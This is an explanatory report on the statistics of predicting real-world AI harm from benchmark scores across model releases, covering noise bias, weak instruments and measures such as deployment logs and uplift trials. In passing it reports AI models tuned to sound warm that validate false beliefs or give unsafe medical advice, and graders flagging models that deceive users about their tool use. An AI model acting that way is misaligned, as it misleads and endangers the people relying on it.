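# Estimating the link between AI benchmark scores and real-world harm across model releases

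## The question and the statistics it needs

AI developers test language models before release, often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Some benchmarks measure ability, such as skill at writing code that exploits a security flaw, and others measure conduct, such as how often the model answers difficult prompts unsafely. After release, a developer may also gather evidence of harm by counting misbehaviour in real conversations or by running trials in which people attempt a risky task with and without the model. A developer with both kinds of data for its past releases can plot the harm measure against the benchmark score, fit a line to the points, and use it to estimate the harm measure for a new release from its score.

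In this report, a release is one version of a model that a developer makes available to users, and the harm outcome is the real-world quantity that the benchmark is meant to predict. Fitting a line that relates the harm outcome to benchmark scores is called regression. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) proposed regressing uplift on benchmark scores to estimate a new minor version's uplift from its scores alone. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a model over conventional tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fitted lines between test scores and misbehaviour rates for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 releases and used them to predict GPT-5.4's rates, as a baseline for judging another method.

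This approach is appealing because a benchmark is quick to run, while a trial with human participants can take months. It is less clear whether the line means anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. In one study it cites, researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Comparing many releases has a statistical fault of its own, though it looks like the natural way to find out how far a given benchmark can be trusted. Explaining that fault requires defining some terms.

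### Five invented releases

In the table below, the score is the percentage of difficult prompts that a release answers unsafely, and harm is the number of incidents per 100,000 conversations. The true values are what a developer would find with unlimited testing, and the measured values are what it finds with limited testing.

| Release | True score | True harm | Measured score | Measured harm |
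|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 14 | 25 | 12 | 15 |
| D | 16 | 35 | 18 | 45 |
| E | 18 | 40 | 18 | 40 |

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Using the true values, we multiply each release's difference from the average score (14) by its difference from the average harm (30), then average the products. Release A is 4 below average on score and 10 below average on harm, so its product is +40. A release above average on one quantity and below average on the other would have a negative product. The five products are 40, 0, 0, 10 and 40, so the covariance is 18.

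That number is hard to interpret because it depends on the units. Dividing it by the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean, here 8) gives the slope, 2.25. This means that each extra percentage point of score goes with 2.25 more incidents per 100,000 conversations. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two variances (8 for score, 50 for harm) gives the correlation, 0.9, which has no units and always lies between −1 and 1. The slope answers the developer's question. If a sixth release scores 20, six points above the average, the line predicts 30 + 6 × 2.25 = 43.5 incidents per 100,000 conversations.

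However, developers can't see the true columns. A benchmark has a finite number of items, and a different set of equally suitable items would have produced a somewhat different score. A harm rate likewise depends on which conversations were sampled. Sampling noise is the part of a measured value that would change if someone drew the items, prompts, conversations or participants again. In the table, chance raised both figures for releases A and D and lowered both for B and C. This could happen if the developer took both figures for a release from the same batch of conversations, and some batches contained more troublesome users than others.

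The measured columns give a covariance of 34 and a slope of 3.04, and the prediction for a score of 20 rises from 43.5 incidents to 48.2. The correlation barely changes, from 0.90 to 0.89, so a plot of the measured points would look about as convincing as a plot of the true ones, even though its slope is a third too steep.

The figure of 34 is a naive covariance, computed directly from measured values, and 18 is the true covariance. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a paper on tests of digital products, similarly distinguishes the true associations between effects from those that appear in finite experiments. It also allows the noise in the two metrics to be correlated.

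Bias is the error that would remain on average if the developer could repeat the exercise many times with fresh items and fresh conversations. If the noise in the scores were unrelated to the noise in the harm rates, the naive covariance would sometimes be too large and sometimes too small, but it would be right on average. (The slope would still be too shallow, because the covariance is divided by the variance of the scores, which noise inflates.) If chance tends to push the scores and the harm rates in the same direction, the naive covariance is biased upward.

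An estimate is consistent if it converges on the true value as the data grow, and a biased estimate can still be consistent. For example, Williams and colleagues estimate the incident rate from K incidents in N conversations as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which keeps the rate above zero even when K is zero. With no incidents in 999 conversations, the formula gives 0.05 per cent. It overstates the rate of rare events on average, so it is biased, but the extra half incident matters less as N grows, and the estimate converges on the true rate.

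The developer can get more data for a comparison across releases by adding releases or by testing each release more thoroughly. An estimate may be consistent under one kind of growth but not the other.

### Random assignment and instruments

The relevant result comes from online experiments, in which a company such as Netflix randomly assigns some users to a changed version of its service and others to the old one. Because random assignment doesn't depend on users' habits, the two groups are alike on average in everything except the change, and any later difference between them beyond sampling noise is the effect of the change.

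The average treatment effect is the average outcome if everyone received the change, minus the average outcome if nobody did. An experiment estimates it as the difference in average outcome between the group that received the change and the group that didn't. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the true average treatment effect, which belongs to the population, from the estimated one, which belongs to the sample. These correspond to the true and measured columns of the table.

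Researchers often cannot assign the treatment they want to study. *Rethinking Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Models through Prediction Validity* (Li, Rudin and McCormick, 2022) uses flu vaccination as an example. People who choose to be vaccinated differ from people who do not, perhaps in age or in how carefully they look after their health, so comparing the two groups' flu rates mixes the effect of the vaccine with those differences. However, a clinic can send reminders to randomly chosen patients. The reminder is then an instrument, a source of variation that changes one variable (vaccination) and affects the outcome (flu) only through that variable.

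As an invented example, suppose the reminder raises the share of patients vaccinated from 40 to 60 per cent and lowers the share who catch flu from 10 to 9 per cent. For every 100 patients, the reminder led 20 more to get the vaccine and prevented one case of flu. Assuming the reminder put nobody off the vaccine, vaccination lowered the risk of flu by 1/20, or 5 percentage points, for the patients who got vaccinated because of the reminder.

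*Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) lists the three conditions behind this reasoning. The instrument must be associated with the treatment, it must share no uncontrolled common cause with the outcome, and it must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Data can confirm the first condition. Tests can show that the other two are false but cannot prove that they are true. Randomly assigning the instrument ensures the second condition but not the third. For example, if the reminder also led patients to wash their hands more often, part of the fall in flu would be due to handwashing.

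An instrument can satisfy all three conditions and still be too weak to use, meaning that its effect is small compared with the noise in measuring that effect. The usual measure of strength is the F statistic. For a single instrument such as the reminder, this is roughly the square of the ratio of the effect to its standard error (the typical size of the noise). Walker and colleagues give 10 as the customary threshold. In a study of 200 patients, half of whom get the reminder, the jump from 40 to 60 per cent has an F statistic of about 8. In a study of 20,000 patients, the same jump has an F statistic of about 830 because the larger sample reduces the noise.

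Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1993) showed in *The Cure Can Be Worse than the Disease* that as an instrument weakens, the estimate moves towards the one an ordinary regression would have given, which the researcher was trying to avoid. In the flu example, if reminders do almost nothing, any difference in vaccination between the groups arises mainly because chance put more careful people into one of them. Careful people get vaccinated more and catch flu less for other reasons, so the estimate again mixes the effect of the vaccine with the effect of being careful.

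Adding more weak instruments does not help either. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger estimated the effect of schooling on earnings, using people's quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling. Bound and his co-authors re-examined a version of that study with 180 such instruments and replaced the real quarters of birth with randomly drawn ones. The estimates and their standard errors were much the same as with the real quarters of birth.

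An archive of online experiments has a similar structure. In the setting that Bibaut and colleagues study, each experiment's random assignment corresponds to the reminder, a quick metric such as short-term use of the service corresponds to vaccination, and a slow metric such as whether subscribers stay corresponds to flu. The company running the experiments wants to know the slope between true effects on the two metrics so that it can judge later changes by the quick metric alone. For AI, the benchmark score would be the quick metric and the harm outcome the slow one.

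### Two meanings of "weak"

A "weak" link between a benchmark and harm can mean either of two things. In a weak relationship, the true slope is small, so even large differences in score come with little difference in harm. Weak experiments are studies whose true effects are small compared with the noise in each study, and both papers on digital products use the phrase in their titles. For releases, the equivalent is a set of versions that differ little from one another and that the developer has measured imprecisely.

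A weak relationship and noisy measurements can each occur without the other. For example, suppose five releases have true scores from 10 to 90 per cent and true harm rates from 30 to 34 incidents per 100,000 conversations. The slope is about 0.05 incidents per point, so the benchmark is nearly useless as a guide to harm. But if the developer used 10,000 test items and ten million conversations for each release, the noise is at most half a point in each score and about half an incident per 100,000 conversations in each harm rate. The naive covariance will therefore be close to the truth, even though the relationship is weak.

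If releases have true scores between 13.5 and 14.5 per cent and the slope is 10 incidents per point, harm runs from 25 to 35 and the benchmark predicts it very well. But with only 200 test items, the noise in each score is about 2.5 points, more than twice the whole range of the true scores. If that noise is unrelated to the noise in the harm rates, the measured slope settles near 0.2 as the developer adds more releases of this kind, and an analyst could easily dismiss a good benchmark as irrelevant. Noise shared by the two measurements would move the slope to a different wrong value, possibly a much larger one.

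Bibaut and colleagues show that when each experiment is small relative to its noise, the slope fitted to estimated effects is biased, and adding more experiments does not make it converge to the true slope. Real archives can be very noisy. In the 262 experiments that Provenzano (2026) analysed in *The Noise Is the Signal*, true effects accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in measured effects on the main long-term metric. He also relays a warning from analysts at Meta that shared noise would produce a correlation between two metrics even if every experiment compared two identical versions of the product.

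A developer with past benchmark scores and incident counts faces two questions. The first is when the naive covariance between scores and harm is wrong for model releases. The second is whether the corrections that statisticians devised for weak experiments fix it, given that developers design their releases rather than assign them at random.

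## Why adding more studies does not remove the error

Online experiments are a good setting for comparing a quick metric with a slow one because users are assigned at random, there are often millions of them, and there are sometimes hundreds of past experiments to use. The bias that Bibaut and colleagues found arises even under these conditions, and a little algebra shows why more experiments do not remove it.

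Their setup has K experiments with n people in each. In every experiment, the company gives a changed version of its service to a random half of the people. It then measures everyone on a quick metric, or proxy, such as clicks, and on the outcome it cares about, such as purchases. The estimated effect on each metric is the difference between the two halves' averages, and each experiment's two estimated effects make one point on a plot. In a comparison of AI releases, K would be the number of releases and n the amount of testing behind each point.

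### Where the extra covariance comes from

An estimated effect is a true effect plus noise. For clicks, call the true effect s and the noise e. For purchases, call them y and u. To keep the algebra short, suppose the effects average zero across experiments, so that the naive covariance is just the average product of the two estimated effects. One experiment's product is

(s + e) × (y + u) = sy + su + ey + eu

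Suppose the company could repeat that experiment many times with new people. The true effects s and y would stay the same, while e and u would change each time and average out to zero. Since s and y are fixed, su and ey would also average out to zero. But eu would not if e and u tend to have the same sign, because two numbers with the same sign have a positive product.

The chance errors in the measured effects on clicks and purchases tend to have the same sign when people who click more also buy more, because both measurements come from the same people. If chance puts more keen shoppers in the half that gets the changed service, that half will click and buy more even if the change does nothing.

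The average size of eu depends on how closely clicks and purchases go together among individual users. Let ω be their covariance among users who have the same version of the service. Averaging over n/2 people divides this by n/2, so the noise in one half's averages has a covariance of 2ω/n. The other half contributes another 2ω/n. (Subtracting its averages flips the sign of its error in clicks and of its error in purchases, which leaves their product unchanged.) The total is 4ω/n, and so

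expected naive covariance = true covariance + (4/n) × ω

If ω differs between experiments, the formula uses its average. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) uses 2/n instead of 4/n only because its n is the number of people in each half.

The noise term does not depend on K. Every experiment's product has the same expected error, so averaging over more experiments does not reduce it, just as weighing someone a thousand times on a scale that reads two kilograms heavy still gives an average two kilograms too high. Doubling n, however, halves the noise term.

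Adding experiments slightly increases the error. An analyst has to subtract the measured average effect, which contains a little of every experiment's noise, and this multiplies the noise term by (1 − 1/K), where K is the number of experiments. The naive covariance therefore contains 90 per cent of the noise term with 10 experiments and 99.9 per cent with 1,000. Bibaut and colleagues leave this factor out, which makes no practical difference for a large archive.

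The variance of the estimated effects on clicks likewise equals the variance of the true effects plus 4/n times the variance of clicks among users. Noise therefore distorts the slope through both the covariance and this variance.

Neither formula is new. Provenzano credits Tom Cunningham and Josh Kim with deriving the decomposition for online experiments in 2022, and traces the underlying model to the statistics of combining medical trials. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a quick measurement, such as antibody levels after vaccination, can substitute for a slow one, such as who falls ill. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, work out how trial size (n) must grow relative to the number of trials (K) for the noise to become negligible. The random error in a covariance shrinks with the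 square root of K, while the noise term shrinks with n. If n grows more slowly than the square root of K, the noise term eventually becomes much larger than the reported margin of error. A company going from 100 experiments to 10,000 would have to make each one more than ten times as large to avoid this.

### An example with the wrong sign

Bibaut and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate the danger. Users who click more also tend to buy more, so the noise in the two metrics is positively correlated. But making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and lower purchases, so the true effects on the two metrics can have a negative covariance.

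Suppose each experiment has 1,000 people. Among users, clicks have a variance of 1,000 and a covariance with purchases of 500. Multiplying by 4/1,000 gives a noise variance of 4 and a noise covariance of 2. Suppose also that the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance with the true effects on purchases of −0.3. The true slope is −0.3, so changes that raise clicks tend to reduce purchases. The naive slope is

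(−0.3 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.34

A company that relied on this figure would launch the clickbait.

More experiments would make the estimated slope more precise without correcting it. Suppose that purchases vary as much among users as clicks do, and that the true effects on purchases have a variance of 0.25. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope would run from about 0.17 to 0.51 with 100 experiments, and from about 0.32 to 0.36 with 10,000. Both intervals exclude the true slope, although the narrower one looks like much better evidence.

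The table shows what happens if the company divides a total of one million users in different ways. The last column is the standard error of the slope.

| Experiments | People in each | Noise variance | Noise covariance | Naive slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.14 |

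The thousand small experiments give the most precise estimate of the slope, but also the most misleading. The estimated slope has the correct sign once each experiment has more than about 6,700 people, because the noise covariance then falls below 0.3. Ten large experiments give nearly the right slope on average, but with only ten points, the estimate from any one set could easily be off by 0.14.

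Testing changes with larger effects would help as much as testing on more people. If every true effect were ten times as large, the true variance would be 100 and the true covariance −30. Even with 1,000 people per experiment, the naive slope would then be (−30 + 2)/(100 + 4), or −0.27.

We need data to tell how often the noise and the true effects point in opposite directions. In Provenzano's archive, they mostly seem to point in the same direction. He compared 69 candidate proxies and found that those whose noise was most correlated with the noise in the main long-term metric also tended to have effects that tracked that metric best. He measured the tracking on separate halves of each experiment's customers, so shared noise could not have produced this match.

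Shared noise still exaggerated how useful a proxy was. Provenzano scored each proxy by the gain from launching the changes it favoured. Proxies chosen without correction scored 0.249 when the decision and the gain were based on data from different customers, but 0.562 when both were based on the same customers.

### Different kinds of noise

The naive slope is a weighted average of the true slope, which describes the effects of the company's changes, and the slope among individual users. In the example, the true slope is −0.3 and the slope among users is 500/1,000 = 0.5, which is positive because people who click more buy more. The weight on the true slope is the proxy's reliability, the share of its measured variance that is true variance. Here the reliability is 1/5, so the naive slope is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.34, as before. As reliability falls, the naive slope moves away from the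 true slope and towards the slope among users.

The error from noise therefore depends on which measurements are noisy and whether they share the same noise. The next table keeps the true effects from the example and varies the noise, which has a variance of 4 wherever it is present.

| Noise | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| In purchases only | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| In both, independent | −0.06 | −0.07 |
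| In both, covariance of 2 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Noise in purchases alone scatters the points up and down, but the slope of the line through them is still right on average. More experiments make it more accurate. But the correlation falls from −0.60 to −0.15 because the noise increases the variance of purchases. An analyst who ranked proxies by correlation could reject a good one just because the outcome was hard to measure.

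Noise in clicks flattens the line because it spreads the points out sideways without any matching change in purchases. If this noise is unrelated to the noise in purchases, the slope shrinks in proportion to the reliability, from −0.30 to −0.06, an effect called attenuation. The slope still has the right sign, and an analyst who knows the reliability can correct it by dividing it by the reliability. Running more experiments doesn't reduce the attenuation, because the reliability depends on the size of each experiment, not on how many there are.

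Correlated noise is more dangerous because it can bias the estimated slope in either direction. It can reverse a relationship, as in the last row, hide a real one, or create one where the true slope is zero. An analyst can't tell which has happened from the plot alone.

### The naive slope as two-stage least squares

Economists found the same bias in two-stage least squares, the standard way of using an instrument, before companies had large archives of online experiments. In the earlier flu vaccine example, the first stage predicts each patient's chance of being vaccinated from the reminder alone, which gives 60 per cent for patients who got a reminder and 40 per cent for the rest. The second stage regresses flu on those predictions and gives the same 5-point reduction in risk as before.

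Bibaut and colleagues point out that the naive slope is this same estimator, with membership of an experiment as the instrument. We can see why by flipping the sign of every measurement in the half that kept the old version. In a tiny experiment, two people with the new version might click 5 and 7 times, and two with the old version 4 and 6 times. After flipping, the values are 5, 7, −4 and −6, which average 0.5. That is half the estimated effect of 1 click, the difference between the group averages of 6 and 5.

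The first stage now predicts each person's flipped clicks from the experiment they were in, and the best prediction is that experiment's average. The second stage regresses flipped purchases on those predictions. Everyone in an experiment has the same prediction, so this gives the same slope as fitting a line through the experiments' averages. Each average is half the corresponding estimated effect, and halving both variables does not change the slope.

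The averaging in the first stage reduces individual noise but does not remove it. Each person's clicks are part of the average used as their prediction, and the same person's purchases are the outcome in the regression. Mikusheva and Sun (2023), in *Weak Identification with Many Instruments*, show that the resulting bias is proportional to the number of instruments divided by the number of people. An archive of K experiments with n people each has K instruments and Kn people, so this ratio is 1/n. Ten times as many experiments bring ten times as many instruments and people, so the ratio does not change.

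They also describe an extreme case with one instrument for every person. The first stage then reproduces each person's value exactly, so two-stage least squares becomes an ordinary regression across people, with all the bias the instruments were meant to remove.

Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, derived the bias for experimental groups and showed that it remains even with infinitely many of them. They then measured the error in simulations that used the pattern of effects from 798 groups in Facebook's experiments, but they set the causal relationship themselves so that they knew the right answer. Two-stage least squares cut the mean squared error by over 70 per cent compared with ordinary regression across people, but its bias did not go away as they added groups. Ignoring the groups whose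 measured effects were hard to tell from noise brought the estimates closer to the truth than adding more groups did.

### How economists came to understand weak instruments

The published version of *Problems With Instrumental Variables Estimation* (Bound, Jaeger and Baker, 1995) shows the drift towards ordinary regression in census records of 329,509 men. Ordinary regression put the gain from an extra year of schooling at about 6.3 per cent of weekly earnings. Two-stage least squares gave 14.2 per cent with three quarter-of-birth instruments (F statistic of 13.5), 8.1 per cent with 30 instruments (F of 4.7), and 6.0 per cent with 28 instruments and finer controls for age (F of 1.6). Both the controls and the number of instruments changed between these versions. But estimates using randomly drawn quarters of birth averaged between 6.0 and 6.2 per cent, almost the same as ordinary regression.

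They also calculated what happens when the number of instruments grows but their average strength does not, which corresponds to adding more experiments of the same size. When the instruments' true effects contribute as much as noise does, two-stage least squares with 10 instruments has about 47 per cent of the bias of ordinary regression. With 100 or 200 instruments, it has about 50 per cent.

The textbook theory did not account for this because it fixed the number of instruments and let the number of people grow without limit. Under that assumption, the first-stage noise vanishes and two-stage least squares is consistent. Bekker (1994), in *Alternative Approximations to the Distributions of Instrumental Variable Estimators*, let both numbers grow together. Two-stage least squares was then inconsistent, and the resulting approximations matched its behaviour better than the traditional ones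 did. An archive of experiments fits Bekker's assumption closely, since every new experiment adds both people and an instrument.

In *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, Staiger and Stock (1997) also studied this kind of bias, but they kept the number of instruments fixed and assumed that the instruments' effects shrink as the sample grows, so that the F statistic stays about the same size. This describes studies in which the instruments are weak even in a huge sample, as in the census data. They also found evidence that researchers were overlooking the problem, since none of the 18 articles they found that used two-stage least squares in the *American Economic Review* from 1988 to 1992 reported the F statistic.

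They also justified using 1/F as a simple measure of the damage. With many instruments, 1/F is approximately the share of ordinary regression's bias that two-stage least squares retains. In the clickbait example, F is the measured variance of the effects on clicks divided by the noise variance, which is 5/4, or 1.25. Two-stage least squares should therefore retain 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the bias. Ordinary regression across users gives a slope of 0.5, which is 0.8 above the true slope of −0.3. Adding 80 per cent of that bias, or 0.64, to the true slope gives 0.34, which equals the naive slope.

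F rises to 3.5 with 10,000 people in each experiment and to 26 with 100,000. At the customary threshold of 10, a tenth of the bias would remain and the naive slope would be −0.22, which has the right sign but understates the harm by about a quarter. Some economists now consider that threshold too low. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) argues that estimates of the return to schooling need an F of at least 50.

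A large archive is still useful once the analyst removes the noise term. Two-stage least squares is consistent only if the average strength of the instruments grows without limit, and adding similar experiments leaves that average unchanged. Mikusheva and Sun explain that corrected estimators only need the total strength to grow faster than the square root of the number of instruments. Adding similar experiments meets this condition, so more experiments bring the corrected estimate closer to the truth.

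### The bias at Netflix

Bibaut and colleagues at Netflix looked for the bias in the company's data. They estimated the effects on one short-term and one long-term metric in 96 comparisons between a treatment group and a control group. The two metrics were highly correlated among users, so the formula predicts positively correlated noise in the estimated effects and a slope that is too steep.

They tested this by cutting each experiment down to a random 15 million users and fitting a line, then cutting each one down to a million users and fitting another. The slope was about 50 per cent larger at a million users than at 15 million. Both fits used the same 96 comparisons, so the number and choice of experiments can't explain the difference.

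Comparing the two slopes also gives a rough estimate of the error in each. If noise adds little to the variance of the short-term metric, the error in the slope is inversely proportional to n, which makes it 15 times as large with a million users as with 15 million. A 50 per cent difference between the slopes then means that the slope is about 56 per cent too steep with a million users and about 4 per cent too steep with 15 million. Even with a million users, which would be ample for most purposes, the noise is still large compared with the small effects of Netflix's changes.

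Bibaut and colleagues then estimated the noise covariance and subtracted it from the naive covariance. This reduced the error by a median of about 63 per cent across the sample sizes they tried. They had no independent record of the true covariance, so they measured the error against the corrected covariance from the full-sized experiments. The test is therefore partly circular, because a mistake in the correction would also affect the covariance they compared against. But the mistake would have to be large to matter much, because the full-sized experiments have the least noise to subtract.

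## Choosing the releases and the measure of harm

To compare releases, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a release, which score to use and which harm to measure. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 139 releases that 11 developers made in 2025. They counted the Pro and Flash versions of a model separately if the developer made separate claims about their performance, but they treated different sizes of the same model as one release. Another rule would give a different number of data points, though counting two nearly identical versions separately adds little information.

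A release can also change after launch. Developers update the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this can alter the model's behaviour without a new version. The analyst therefore needs to record when each release was in use and any updates made during that period.

Each release's score has to come from the same test under the same conditions. Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, each graded for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of Cybench results. In the original Cybench study, models working without guidance solved no task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models with its own scaffolding, the software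 that lets a model run commands and try again, and all five reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken up to 32 minutes. GPT-4o was in both studies. An analyst who mixed the two sets would mistake a difference in scaffolding for a difference between releases.

The test also has to distinguish between the releases. Once every model gets nearly everything right, the true scores hardly vary and most of the variation in measured scores is noise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum. They also avoid benchmarks that rely on another AI system for grading, because scores from an old grader can't be compared with scores from a new one.

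### Levels or changes

The analyst can compare levels, meaning each release's score and harm rate, or the changes in them from one release to the next. The two comparisons can give very different answers, as in this invented series of true values.

| Release | Score | Harm | Change in score | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 20 | | |
| G | 54 | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| H | 62 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
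| I | 66 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| J | 74 | 36 | 8 | 3 |

The levels of score and harm have a correlation of 0.98, and the slope is 0.66. But harm rose by an average of 4 after both the 8-point and the 4-point jumps in score, so the changes in score and harm have a covariance of zero.

Benchmark scores and harm levels are correlated here because both rise over time. Harm might have risen because users were learning to ask for riskier things, regardless of the model's score. This is a common risk with AI benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even scores on safety benchmarks often track general capability, which tends to improve with each generation. Almost any benchmark would therefore correlate with almost any harm that grew over the same years.

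Using changes removes a steady trend, because the trend adds the same amount to every change and adding a constant doesn't affect covariance. But changes are noisier than levels, because each change is the difference between two measured values and contains the noise of both. Suppose the noise in each score above has a variance of 4. The true levels have a variance of 73, so their reliability is 95 per cent. The true changes have a variance of only 4 and their noise has a variance of 8, so their reliability is 33 per cent. Independent noise would shrink the estimated slope to a third of its true size, and noise shared with the harm measure would distort it far more than in levels.

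Successive changes are also not independent, and five releases give only four of them. If release H scores too high by luck, the measured change from G to H will be too large and the change from H to I too small.

It makes sense to fit both levels and changes. If a steep slope in levels disappears in changes, either a shared trend produced the slope or the changes are too noisy to show it. Checking the reliability of the changes helps to tell which.

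### Four measures of harm

Analysts have four main kinds of harm outcome to choose from.

| Harm outcome | What it measures | Main sources of noise | Link to a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rates in deployment logs | Bad responses in real use | Rare events, grading errors, shifting traffic | Recorded |
| Uplift trials | Extra success at a risky task | Few participants | Set by the experimenter |
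| Incident databases | Harm that somebody reported | Uneven reporting and coding | Often unknown |
| Expert estimates | Experts' beliefs about harm | Disagreement and misreading | Assumed from the score |

**Deployment logs** are the closest fit for the comparison because the developer knows which version produced each response. Williams and colleagues used automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. But logs record what the model did, and rarely what happened to anyone afterwards. The sample also left out business customers, software built on the model, conversations with attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

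Even with a large sample, the median variation in rates within one release's period of use was larger than the median change between adjacent releases, although the biggest differences were between releases. Williams and colleagues caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments affect this comparison. Still, a release's rate in its first month may differ from its rate three months later, and reading more conversations from the first month would not reveal that.

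Vaccaro and colleagues say **uplift trials** should compare people who have ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the model, and the model alone. Their uplift ratio, U, is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it, so a ratio of 2 means the model doubled performance. Researchers can't ethically ask participants to build a weapon, so they use safer stand-in tasks, and success on these may not carry over to building a real weapon.

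In a trial, the experimenter chooses the model, so the link to a release is certain. But trials are often small, and one of Anthropic's had 24 participants, with eight in each condition. A trial in the company's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, while a later trial with the same kind of task gave the same model a ratio of 1.5. The later trial put Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.2 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so chance or a difference in method can evidently change the ratio more than a new model does.

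The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but nobody can fit a line through an infinite value. The difference in success rates between the groups avoids this problem.

**Incident databases** record events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database held 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some of this 55 per cent rise could reflect more use of AI or more attention from journalists. Human editors review each submission, and the database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The totals for past years also keep changing. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically in several languages, counted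 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025.

Weighting incidents by severity adds more noise. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated 10 incidents on 10 types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MIT suggests incomplete incident reports as one reason the reviewers disagreed.

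The biggest obstacle to comparing releases is attributing incidents to them. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about scammers who had impersonated him with AI-generated video, but Stanford HAI's account doesn't identify the model they used. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic language shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. The product and date are clear in that case, but the filters may have mattered more than the model version. Even if every incident in 2025 came from one of that year's 139 releases and had been traced to it, there would be fewer than three incidents per release on average. Chance alone typically changes a count that small by more than half.

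**Expert estimates** can cover harms that are too rare or too new to count. In the Cybench study, Murray and colleagues described a criminal group attacking a large company and asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group was to create malware successfully. The starting figure, without a language model, was 25 per cent. The experts then looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if its model could solve that task but nothing harder.

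The estimates rose to between 30 and 35 per cent for the models of the time, and to between 40 and 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and Murray and colleagues dropped two of the seven for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would greatly help criminals with limited technical skill, while the other thought it would add little, because real malware is much messier than isolated puzzles. Some participants also felt tempted to raise their estimate each time just because the tasks were getting harder.

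The experts estimated each release's harm from its benchmark score, so a line through their estimates would fit closely. Any two releases with the same score get the same estimate. The slope usefully summarizes what experts expect, but it can't confirm that the benchmark predicts harm.

The same applies to the larger risk models in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks as their main indicators because they found incident reports too scarce, and because uplift results apply to one model and soon become obsolete. Experts then judge how each part of a scenario changes with the benchmark score. To check the baseline figures, which describe a world without AI assistance and draw on historical cases, Murray and colleagues planted three false probabilities among the twelve that one expert reviewed, and the expert objected to all three. This is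 encouraging for the baseline figures, but it did not test the experts' judgements about how scores relate to risk.

### Harm per use and total harm

A deployment log measures harm per use, while an incident database counts total harm, which is harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose one release causes 20 incidents per 100,000 conversations and is used in 10 million conversations, while its successor causes 10 per 100,000 and is used in 100 million. The successor's incident rate is half as high, but total incidents rise from 2,000 to 10,000.

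If better models attract more users, total harm will rise with capability scores even when the models become safer to use. Total harm also grows the longer a release stays in service. For most comparisons, it is better to fit the line to harm per use, then multiply the prediction by the expected number of uses.

Measuring misuse takes more care because a capable model may also lead more people to attempt attacks. Murray and colleagues separate four factors in their risk models: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. A model could raise any of these, and the success rate per attempt would not capture an increase in attempts.

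A failure rate on a benchmark is not a harm rate per use either, because benchmarks contain far more dangerous requests than ordinary traffic does. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

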